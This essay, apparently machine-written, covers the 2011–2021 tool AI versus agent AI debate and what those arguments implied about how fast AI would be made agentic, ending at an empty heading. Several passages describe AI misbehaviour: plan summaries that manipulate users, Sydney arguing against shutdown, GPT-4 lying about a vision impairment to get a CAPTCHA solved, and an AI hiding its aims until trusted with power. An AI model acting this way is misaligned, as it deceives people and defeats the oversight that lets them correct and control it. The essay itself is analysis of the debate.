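# What pace of agentization pre-2022 tool AI arguments actually implied

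## The dispute over tool AI and agent AI, 2011 to 2021

A tool AI works out and displays options or answers and leaves every action to a person. An agent AI carries out the actions it selects without a person approving each one. Between 2011 and 2021, a small group of writers, most of them worried about the risks of very capable AI, argued over whether advanced systems would be tools or agents and how much safer tools would be. Several expected agentization, in which systems used as tools come to be used as agents.

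The dispute grew out of an evaluation of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on "Friendly AI", the problem of giving an artificial general intelligence (AGI) goals that would not end in disaster. An AGI is a machine as capable as people across all kinds of intellectual work. Karnofsky thought the institute's staff took it for granted that an AGI would have goals and act on them, even though most software does not.

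### Karnofsky's two steps

The definition that later writers quoted comes from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, an essay on LessWrong, the online forum where most of the dispute took place. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, so that it would get a discussion of its own. It describes both kinds of system as two-step programs, and they share the first step:

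1. Calculate which action A would score highest on some measure P, given a fixed body of data D.
2. In a tool, report the calculation to the user: the action, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. In an agent, execute A.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program compares possible routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can print the route, ignore it, or change the settings to get another. The program does not drive the car, and Karnofsky argued that it has no reason to "trick" anyone. Some software can run as either a tool or an agent. IBM's question-answering system Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have shown its top candidates on a screen with a score beside each.

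Karnofsky's argument assumed that programmers can isolate the calculating step in the code and choose what the program does next. He believed this was true of nearly all modern software, so he thought tool mode should be the default picture of AGI and that anyone who expected an agent needed to argue for it. He was less sure that intelligence itself can always be separated into listing actions, scoring them and only then acting, and called this an intuition that he did not hold with high confidence.

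Karnofsky also distinguished the tool from an older idea, the "oracle", which the institute's writers pictured as an AI with its own goals, confined to a box and made to answer questions. A tool in his sense has no goals of its own, so it doesn't need to be confined. His critics mostly doubted that this difference would remain once someone tried to build such a tool.

### The texts in order

The earliest text is Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, an edited record of a phone call and the six weeks of emails that followed. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, defended the institute's work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of code, ending with a command to report the best action. Tallinn answered that a simple main loop would turn it into something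 that acts.

Karnofsky's essay followed on 11 May 2012. Five days later Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied with *Tools versus agents* (2012), which argues that most of the danger lies in the tool's summary of its own plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded on 12 June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that building a safe tool would require much the same mathematics and people as building a safe agent.

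Armstrong returned to the subject in July 2014 with *Tools want to become agents*, which is a few paragraphs long. It argues that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan will often be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose tenth chapter sorts advanced AI into four "castes". *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), written for an online reading group, lists them as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Bostrom warned that a tool with a powerful enough internal search might begin to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

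Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publishes as Gwern, posted *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* online in 2016. Gwern argues that agents should outcompete tools because they save the time and money spent on human approval, and because they learn better by choosing what to learn from. Gwern has kept revising the essay. The current version cites papers from 2022 and mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so a given sentence may not date from 2016.

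Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) largely took the other side. In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general capability comes from many systems doing bounded tasks. Gwern's reading list describes the report as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically, but Drexler was not dismissing agents. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah both responded in 2019, asking whether such an arrangement would hold up against more general agents. In late 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed related questions in a long written dialogue. By then the tool question had become part of a larger argument about whether safe planning systems were possible.

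Gwern's essay wrongly dates Karnofsky's essay to May 2013, and people copy the error. The index on LessWrong's *Tool AI* page dates Karnofsky's essay to 11 May 2012 and Yudkowsky's reply to 12 June 2012, eleven months before the date Gwern gives for the original.

### An argument about safety

The critics attacked the word "report". Armstrong pointed out that a superintelligent planner's best plan will consist of thousands of small instructions, such as funding a particular laboratory, emailing a politician or typing certain commands, rather than a single line like "cure all diseases". A person can judge such a plan only by its summary, so that judgment depends on how the program selects summaries. If the criterion is that people in the future will agree the summary was good, a plan that ends by altering people's minds until they agree scores very well. The designers also cannot have the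 program list several summaries and then choose the best one themselves, because they do not know what the summaries leave out of the underlying plans.

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about design, writing that Karnofsky's sketch has four components whose workings nobody had explained: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts consequences, one that finds good plans without checking every possible plan, and one that explains the result. An example he borrowed from a commenter shows how the explanation can go wrong even if every statement in it is true. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

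This is a strong argument against treating "it only makes suggestions" as a guarantee of safety. It is weaker against Karnofsky's more modest claim that a tool is safer than an agent built from the same parts, which the critics partly accepted. Armstrong thought a tool "slightly safer" than a free agent. He noted that an agent could carry out a plan that began by killing named people one after another, but a tool could not, because its human users would stop after the first death or two. Karnofsky also printed a comment from the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, who considered the tool objection mistaken but admitted that the institute had never answered it clearly in writing.

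Hardly anyone in the dispute asked when tools would become agents. In June 2011 Tallinn pressed Karnofsky to quantify his remark that AGI was very far off, and suggested at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades. Karnofsky found that estimate reasonable and did not think it a key point of disagreement. By "far" he had meant that many useful narrow AIs would come first. Both men were discussing when AGI would arrive, and neither estimated how long an AGI that arrived as a tool would remain one, although they disagreed sharply about whether it would. Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's view as near-certainty that the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but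 was close enough to continue the discussion.

A reader of Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* asked him directly whether tools would turn into agents a little with each generation, after some particular invention, or in one sudden breakthrough. Armstrong called the question complicated and interesting but said that his argument did not depend on the answer. He was right, because the argument is about which plan a tool would rank first, and whether it holds does not depend on how quickly tools become agents.

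*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), by Steven Byrnes, a physicist working on AI safety and a defender of tool AI, considers the idea that an oracle might need to last only until it had made all present thinking about AI obsolete. Byrnes disliked this as an excuse for having no plan, but saw "a kernel of truth" in it. He did not give a number of years either.

Near the end of the 2011 emails, Karnofsky wrote that, apart from some philosophy about handling uncertainty, he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about how people would be likely to use a given sort of AI. The pace of agentization depends on how people use AI, and both men left that question to intuition.

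### Three meanings of "agent"

The writers also used "agent" in at least three senses, sometimes more than one within a page. Two appear in the same essay by Karnofsky. His two-step definition counts anything that executes the action it has calculated as an agent. His Google Maps passage describes an agent as "taking actions in order to maximize a utility parameter", which is a much stronger requirement.

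In the thinnest sense of "agent", an agent is anything that acts. When Karnofsky said that software normally makes suggestions to people, Yudkowsky replied with a list of software that doesn't: a computer reallocates its memory without asking permission, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. All of these fit the two-step definition of an agent. By that standard, agents were everywhere in 2012, and nobody worried about the ones that controlled fuel injection.

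A system administrator, commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described routinely setting up programs to work unsupervised for long periods. The administrator would write a program that answered a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible, often as a "daemon", a program that runs in the background with no user attached. The administrator called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent a natural progression, but could not imagine an administrator wanting such a program to improve itself. The programs took over chores the administrator already understood, and the administrator still chose what to pursue.

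Bostrom's "sovereign" is an agent in the fullest sense, a system that pursues open-ended goals. Tallinn, who knew the classification before the book came out, described it as having "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world". The Singularity Institute feared this kind of agent, and Karnofsky accused the institute's writers of building it into their definitions, as when the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in a 2008 paper, defined any artificial intelligence as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting. Some readers found the idea unclear. In a LessWrong post titled *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a user asked what separates a tool ordered to reach a goal from an agent programmed with the same goal.

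Whether Google Maps counts as a tool or an agent depends on which meaning of the terms one chooses. Karnofsky used it as his model of a tool. Gwern noted that Google very probably runs constant experiments on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, that millions of drivers follow the directions, and that the system receives data on what they do. Gwern called the service a "secret agent" because, as a whole, it has a reward and a wide range of actions. Both descriptions are fair, since Karnofsky was considering a single request for a route and Gwern was considering the company's whole operation.

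It is hard to date the arrival of agents because a system can have some features of an agent but lack others. A thermostat acts, and a background program may run unattended for a year, but neither has an open-ended goal. Two people can therefore look at the same system in the same year and disagree about whether agents have arrived.

### Language models, reinforcement learning and execution loops

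From 2011 to 2014, writers took their examples from route planners, quiz systems and chess programs, but language models would become the test of their arguments. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. During training, a program feeds the network a passage, compares the network's prediction of the next word or piece of a word with the one that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers to make the right one slightly more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network can produce text one piece at a time, such as an answer, computer code, or an action written out in words, like a command to open a file.

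In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it according to the reward that follows. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which took it to about professional strength. Then it played against itself with winning as the reward, reached positions that had never come up in human games, and became stronger than any person.

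Gwern's essay more or less equates agents with systems trained in this way, which conflates how a system learned with what people let it do. AlphaGo could display the move it rated highest and leave a person to decide whether to play it. A model trained only to predict text can also take actions if another program carries out what it writes. Gwern moved partway towards this view after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, adding a note to the essay that the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved able to imitate agents from text prediction alone.

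The "other program" is an execution loop. It sends the model a task and a list of permitted actions, and the model returns the next action as text. The loop carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a message that the work is done or the loop reaches a limit. If the task is to fix a bug, the model might first return a command to run the tests. The loop runs them and sends back the error message. The model then returns a change to one line, and the loop makes the change and runs the tests again.

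Without the loop, a language model fits Karnofsky's definition of a tool, though not quite for his reason. It need not list possible actions and score them, but it outputs text, and whoever receives the text decides whether to act on it. With the loop, it is an agent in the thin sense, and if the loop can run for hours, in the unsupervised sense too. An open-ended goal would have to come from the instructions or from training rather than from the loop. The programmer can also add a line that pauses the loop before each action until somebody presses a key, and can remove it in seconds. The line puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or perform a step before the process can continue.

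## How to get a pace from an argument without dates

The writers in this dispute rarely said when tools would give way to agents, but several said what would cause the change. Tallinn thought a good enough predictor needed only a simple main loop to become an agent. In the current text of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects people to prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse". To get a date from such a condition, one must also know when AI will meet it and how long people will then take to hand over the work.

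### The date formula

For any one kind of work, such as fixing software bugs or driving a taxi:

agentization date = capability date + conversion lag

The capability date is when a system first meets the condition that an author says will trigger agentization in a given kind of work. The conversion lag is the time from that date until agents do most of that work. If agents first meet the condition for bug fixing in 2024 and first fix most bugs in 2027, the lag is three years.

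For driving, the capability date is the date on which a program can drive well enough, and the conversion lag starts then. Google Maps could find good routes long before any car could drive itself, so for years it displayed directions and people did the driving. Someone who counted those years as conversion lag would wrongly conclude that people are very slow to adopt agents. Gwern points out that people asking for directions really want "to be at our destination without doing any driving", and a route finder can't provide that.

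The lag also depends on whose condition one uses. A program might be able to choose and carry out actions (roughly Tallinn's condition) several years before it does the job nearly as well as a person with a tool (roughly Gwern's). The lag in the same history could then be five years by Tallinn's condition and one year by Gwern's. A lag based on one author's condition therefore can't be added to the date when another author's condition is met.

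Arguments about tools and agents mostly concern the trigger and the lag, while the capability date usually comes from a separate opinion about how fast AI research will go. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, was unusually open about this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave probabilities for events "by 2070", but he chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He added that his main arguments do not depend on when the systems arrive.

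An example with invented numbers shows why the two parts need separate marks. Suppose Ana and Ben, both writing in 2015, agree that agents will do most bug fixing three years after the first agent that fixes bugs as reliably as a programmer. Ana expects that agent in 2025. Ben thinks AI research is going slowly and expects it in 2045. Carla expects it in 2016 but thinks companies will take ten years to trust it. Suppose the agent then arrives in 2023, and agents are fixing most bugs by 2026.

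| | Capability date | Conversion lag | Agentization date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2025 | 3 years | 2028 |
| Ben | 2045 | 3 years | 2048 |
| Carla | 2016 | 10 years | 2026 |
| Invented history | 2023 | 3 years | 2026 |

Ben was 22 years out because he was wrong about AI research, but he was exactly right about how companies would treat a working agent. Carla was wrong about both, but her errors cancelled out. Anyone who checks only the last column will miss this and praise Carla, forgive Ana and dismiss Ben.

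The real record from 2022 to 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. If agents spread quickly in some kind of work, AI may have met the condition sooner than people expected, people may have handed over the work quickly once it did, or both may have happened.

Separating the two is harder in practice than in the table, because AI keeps improving after the capability date. Part of the lag may be spent waiting for agents to improve from adequate to clearly better, and fast research shortens that wait too. An author who expected a three-year lag presumably assumed a particular speed of research, but hardly any authors stated what speed they assumed.

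Where people still do most of a kind of work that agents can already do, we can infer only a minimum lag from the record. The lag can also be negative, if companies hand work to agents that don't yet meet the condition. That would suggest the author picked the wrong condition.

### Dated statements from before 2022

The earliest dated estimate is from June 2011, when Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, or by June 2031. This is a weak prediction to test, because someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then expects that it probably won't. On the phone the month before, Tallinn had also put the chance of a "hard takeoff", a jump in machine intelligence too fast for people to react to, in double digits for this century. Both numbers belong on the capability side of the formula.

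It is unclear what would count as meeting Tallinn's date. At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition requires autonomy, a system that leaves every action to a person can't be an AGI, however capable it is. Karnofsky's tool-AGI is then a contradiction in terms, and nobody could observe a lag between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of agents. In the email with his 10% estimate, Tallinn used a different standard, a system that does every intellectual task better than the best human teams. A tool could meet that standard, though it is very demanding.

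Carlsmith's report of April 2021 comes closer to dating agency itself. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build what he called APS systems. Given that, he gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. Multiplying the two gives 52% for both. An APS system has three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.
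- **Agentic planning:** it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would lead to.

Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner requires much more than acting without approval. It also doesn't match the usual division between tools and agents, since he allowed that a system which can only answer questions may qualify if it plans in order to choose its answers. AlphaGo qualifies under his definition. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own. He thought it was an open question whether GPT-3 qualified, because its output alone could not settle it.

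Carlsmith's 80% refers to incentives to build agentic systems, not to their adoption. He used "incentives" in a weak sense: if people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables. Incentives to build agents can likewise exist even if nobody wants agency for its own sake. Most of his remaining 20% went to the possibility that collections of specialized systems, or neural networks that do no agentic planning, would do the work just as well. Both probabilities have the same deadline, 2070, so they are compatible with a lag of a month or of thirty years.

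Carlsmith also collected other people's dates, and all of them are about capability. Cotra's model gave a probability above 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. In April 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI. In a 2017 survey of AI experts, the median chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was framed. For "full automation of labor" by the same year, it was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith called the experts' views notably inconsistent and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight. That seems right, and it is a reason not to read the gap between those answers as a conversion lag.

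In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the report's 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 "much too low". This need not be a disagreement about pace, because the 5% comes from multiplying the probabilities of six premises, most of which concern whether people can keep such systems safe. Two people could agree on every date and still reach very different estimates.

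The most concrete forecast is *What 2026 looks like*, which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published on 6 August 2021. It describes the following years one at a time. Near the beginning, people are "dreaming of" general-purpose assistants that could use the internet for them. A user would type an instruction to buy a USB stick, and the assistant would compare prices and reviews and make the purchase. This is agency in the ordinary sense, in a specific kind of work, and it is about as close as anyone came before 2022 to dating agency itself.

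In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander later judged that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected AI to first beat humans at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but according to the article both happened in late 2022. The *Diplomacy* forecast was off by about three years, even though Kokotajlo made it little more than a year before the event and Alexander considered him an exceptionally good forecaster. Capability dates from 2011 should therefore have margins of error much wider than three years.

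### Verdicts since 2023

On 8 April 2023, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ben West asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum whether the old predictions could now be scored. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) contrasted Karnofsky's statement that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work" with the replies by Yudkowsky and Gwern.

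JP Addison answered the next day that both camps had been "fairly wrong". A single system had proved useful for far more things than the tool camp would have predicted, but current systems were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had expected so much general ability to require agency. Addison still thought that AI would probably become agentic.

Another user, Habryka, objected that the models predict text by humans, who are "pretty agentic", and that Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had tried to talk people out of shutting it down. Addison replied that such a system is agentic relative to a rock, but not relative to an AI that can pass the law school entrance exam. Addison was comparing a system's agency with its intelligence, so AI could become more agentic every year and still not count as agentic if its intelligence grew faster.

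Kokotajlo joined on 10 April and put a date on his own view. He thought it "pretty clear now" that AI was heading towards agents by default. He would count himself "very wrong and very surprised" if, five years later, the most advanced systems:

- were still basically autocomplete;
- could not take long series of actions, with input after each one, while humans were out of the loop;
- could not learn while in use;
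- and had stayed that way for reasons other than a coordinated slowdown.

Kokotajlo loses only if all four conditions hold at the April 2028 deadline, and the one about long series of actions has already failed. By 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI agents, had recorded exponential growth in the length of tasks that agents could complete. He has therefore passed his own test early. Someone who thinks a proper agent must keep learning on the job could set a stricter test.

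West's question also drew answers on LessWrong, under *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. One reader there gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was winning in the end, because people were turning these models into agents "as fast as possible". This is compatible with Addison's verdict, which was about what GPT-4 was like in April 2023 rather than what people were doing with it.

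GPT-4 has been cited both as lacking agency and as showing it. Addison's example of missing agency was that ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had to "coax and prod" GPT-4 into doing things that even rudimentary agency should have produced. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites GPT-4 as a model that took initiative because it got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites) by pretending to have a vision impairment. I don't see how looking harder at GPT-4 could settle the disagreement, because the two sides were using different thresholds for agency.

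That page is also the closest thing to a recent verdict from Yudkowsky. It gives two reasons why AI won't remain a tool: training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and companies want agents because "it makes business sense". Its evidence for the second reason includes a January 2025 post in which OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. This supports Gwern's economic argument more directly than it supports Yudkowsky's own 2012 reply, which was mostly about how hard it would be to design a safe tool. West summarized the part of that reply about the future as the claim that tool AI is "not obviously" how people will develop AGI, which is so cautious that it was unlikely to be wrong.

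Karnofsky's views have shifted further. Another respondent to West said in 2023 that Karnofsky's beliefs on the subject had "changed a lot since 2012". By July 2025, he was working at Anthropic. In an interview recorded that month, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that an AI that wanted to take over might do best by behaving perfectly and waiting, because people would put it in charge of "more and more stuff" anyway. Asked to rate how well humanity was handling AI from 0 to 10, he said it was probably close to 0 and described companies racing as fast as they could.

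In 2011 he had told Tallinn that people don't connect software to something that acts "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". The contrast suggests that he now expects a much shorter conversion lag, though he did not put it in those terms. That would be a change of mind about how people behave, and it has no bearing on whether a programmer could build an AGI that only displays its answers.

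In *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) moved the capability date for general agents earlier but kept his low opinion of their value. He went through his 2019 report section by section and found that "we seem to be in an AI-services world". But he had pictured specialized systems for specialized services, and a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and hold a conversation. General agents therefore looked "more directly accessible than previously thought", and he considered their development likely. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single agents were worth more than an arrangement of task-focused ones. If he was right about their value, the lag for single general agents should be long wherever buyers choose on value alone.

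Gwern has kept the prediction and added evidence for it. In one addition to the essay, Gwern writes that the United States had insisted it would never use fully autonomous military drones, but "within a few years, by 2019", Pentagon papers had begun to retreat from that. This is one of the few places where Gwern describes a pace, but it is the pace of a change in official language, which may come well before or well after a change in what drones do.

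### Rules against hindsight

Anyone who knows what happened between 2022 and 2026 will be tempted to treat an old sentence that merely allowed for those events as a forecast of them. The simplest protection is to judge authors only by what they wrote before 2022. Drexler's remark that general agents look accessible can't count as a success for his 2019 report, because he made it after GPT-4 came out. Similarly, only Carlsmith's original estimate of about a 5% chance of catastrophe counts, because the increase to more than 10% comes from a May 2022 note in later copies of his report.

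Revised pages, such as Gwern's essay, make this harder. In April 2023, a user called RobertM quoted the essay's passage on planning inside tools in a post under West's question. The passage now has one more footnote than it did then.

A quotation like that shows the wording as of April 2023, which is too late to be of much use here. For a sentence that matters, one needs an archived copy of the page from before 2022. If none exists, it is best to treat the sentence as undated.

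Carlsmith's collection of outside opinions, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, needs similar care. He posted it in December 2021, then added one review in October 2022, another in July 2023, and a set from "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) in October 2023. Averaging all the probabilities on that page would mix forecasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

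Since hardly anyone gave a lag in years, most of the numbers in this comparison have to be inferences, and each should be labeled as one. An email Karnofsky wrote on 15 June 2011 shows how easily an inference could be mistaken for a prediction. He imagined that he had just switched on a tool-AGI, felt confident of "at least a week head start" on everyone else, and thought a week would be plenty of time to build a lead nobody could overcome. One can infer that his argument required the tool to remain a tool for only about a week. But Karnofsky was estimating how far behind his rivals would be, and he never predicted that tools would turn into agents after a week or any other period.

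## Turning a predictor into an agent with a simple loop

Tallinn's argument in the same correspondence implies one of the shortest waits in the dispute. He thought a few lines of code separated a good predictor from an agent, so somebody would probably build the first agent within days or weeks of getting the predictor. Karnofsky doubted that sensible people would connect the two, which implies a long wait. Both paces are inferences, and they concern only the first agent rather than the whole conversion lag, since one hobbyist can build a first agent in a weekend.

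### The main loop in the 2011 emails

Tallinn introduced the idea on 13 May 2011, three days after the phone call. In his email exchange with Karnofsky, he considered an oracle that could work out how to improve itself but for some reason never did. He thought this was unstable, because "a trivial 'master' program with a measurable goal" might be connected to the oracle, on purpose or through a bug. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the oracle about which data packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program needs very little intelligence, because it only has to hold the goal, query the oracle and carry out the answer.

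Karnofsky replied on 15 May that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you manage to hook the car up to it, and he called doing so "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Ten days later Tallinn asked him whether it wasn't "rather trivial" to turn the Google Maps AGI into a genie (Bostrom's word for a system that fulfils wishes) or a sovereign by adding a main loop that uses the predictor to maximize some explicit goal.

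"Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered. His doubt was about what the loop could achieve once it was running, not about the programming. He reasoned that a program that can only send packets of data might not accomplish as much as a healthy person with plenty of money. The usual reply is that a smarter machine would work out how to overpower humans, just as humans worked out how to kill elephants, and he thought this was probably right.

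In the same email, Karnofsky sketched a loop of his own, so the two hardly disagreed about the code itself. He wrote that if he owned such a system and were greedy and unethical, he might have it modify its own prediction function, calculate a plan for taking over the world, and repeat until the plan was fast and certain enough. Then it should "end loop and display action to me". The last thing he would want was for the system to take its own actions in the world.

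### What a modern loop does

The execution loops behind language-model agents turned out to be close to Tallinn's master program. A very short Python program by jefftriplett uses a few lines to give the model the role of a coding agent that can read and write files, and to prompt it for "the next command required to progress your goal", or the word DONE when it has finished.

Suppose a user gives a loop like this the job of freeing up space on a full disk.

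1. **Goal.** The program joins the standing instructions and the user's request into one block of text.
2. **Model call.** It sends the text to the model. In a bare loop the model keeps no memory between calls, so the text has to contain everything relevant.
3. **Tool call.** The model returns a command that lists the largest folders. Nothing has happened to the computer yet. A tool would stop here and show the command to the user.
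4. **Execution.** The program passes the command to the operating system, which runs it.
5. **Result.** The program adds the list of folders to the end of the text.
6. **Next call.** It sends the longer text back to the model, which now returns a command to delete a folder of temporary files. The program runs that too, and adds the result.
7. **Stopping rule.** The cycle ends when the model returns DONE, when the program reaches a limit on calls or spending, or when the user interrupts it.

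Tallinn's version was slightly more elaborate because his master program maximized something measurable. The loop above has only a sentence as its goal and no measure of success. DONE means only that the model has produced that word, which it may do too early or never.

*Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020), posted two months after OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3, described the early design closest to Tallinn's. Gao proposed asking a language model what actions were possible and how much reward each sequence of actions would bring, searching for the best sequence, and translating it into code or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Gao called this a thought experiment because GPT-3 "just isn't good enough at world modelling". The loops that later became widely used mostly left out the search and just asked the model for the next command.

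### From GPT-3 to Claude Code

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users in June 2020. A forum commenter later recalled that somebody had connected it to a command line within a few weeks and tried to make it run by itself. The comment is weak evidence because it gives no name, program or log. Better evidence from that summer covers only half of a loop, translating a request into a command that somebody still has to run. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos* mentions that GPT-3 could turn plain English into terminal commands, and swyx (2020), in *gpt3-list*, catalogued a demonstration of shell commands alongside dozens of others.

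In an example of the whole loop from 17 June 2021, the developer Sharif Shameem (sharifshameem, 2021) gave GPT-3 control of the Chrome browser and the objective "please buy me Airpods". A web page's code was too long for GPT-3 to process at once, so Shameem's program split the page into pieces and had GPT-3 propose one click or keystroke for each. Another call to GPT-3 then picked the best proposal, "sort of like a tournament bracket". The system reached the product page but then got sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy.

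In September 2022 Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting company GitHub, posted a similar demonstration (natfriedman, 2022) after playing with the idea for "the last couple days". He called it "quite flakey" and said the hardest part, which he had hired help for, was getting the web page out of Chrome in a form that GPT-3 could read in a single prompt. One person replied that they had tried it on Walmart's site, which blocked it as a bot after about five seconds.

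In October 2022, ReAct, a paper by researchers at Princeton and Google, gave the pattern a standard form, in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning, then an action, then receives the result and reasons again. Programmers soon copied it. One of them, jla, applied it to shell commands in *GPT in the Shell* and warned that the program would use up paid credits quickly and could destroy all the user's data. In another GPT-3 experiment, goodside did the master program's job by hand, pasting the model's Python code into an interpreter and pasting the output back.

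The last GPT-3 example, *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (December 2022), describes a program that answers questions about the user's own computer. It asks GPT-3 for a command, runs it unchecked, and sends the output back to GPT-3 for a final answer. Its author published the program but advised people not to use it, and marked the running of unchecked commands as "the completely reckless part".

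OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March. Auto-GPT broke a user's goal into tasks and worked through them. It asked for approval before each action unless the user switched on a "continuous mode", described in its instructions as potentially dangerous. On the project's chat server, a popular test was reportedly to tell it to make paperclips, a joke about a thought experiment in which an AI with that goal destroys the world. Auto-GPT attracted enormous attention, but it completed very little of the work users gave it.

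Companies began selling such loops in 2024 and 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic released a public test of "computer use", which lets its model Claude move a cursor and type. OpenAI's browser agent Operator came out in January 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in February, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex that spring. *Give your LLM a terminal*, an essay about using agents for office work, describes command-line access as mainstream for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

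| Model | Available to outside users | Early loop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | June 2021, Shameem's browser program | 12 months at most |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 30 March 2023, Auto-GPT | 16 days at most |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025, Claude Code | none |

The twelve-month gap for GPT-3 is an upper limit, and it would shrink to a few weeks if the forum recollection is right. It also partly reflects limited access, since OpenAI admitted people to GPT-3 gradually. By 2025 there was no gap, because Anthropic released the model and the loop together.

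Tallinn was right about how easy the loop would be. Friedman needed a few days and some hired help, and the others were working on hobby projects. Karnofsky's claim about what would be "tempting" held up poorly, since people connected GPT-3 and GPT-4 to browsers and command lines for fun, and some of them warned others not to. One could defend him by saying that he meant a predictor powerful enough to be frightening, and nobody was frightened of GPT-3. That is a fair reading of the emails, but it limits his claim to dangerous systems, and people got used to connecting models to the world long before the models were dangerous.

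His doubt about what a loop could accomplish held up better, but for a different reason from the one he gave. He had worried that a program sending packets would lack a body and money. Shameem's program had the browser and online shop it needed to buy headphones, but it failed because it clicked on the wrong things.

Neither man seems to have pictured people building agents this early. Tallinn's condition was a predictor better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, but people were building agents years before such a predictor existed.

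### From a working loop to a useful product

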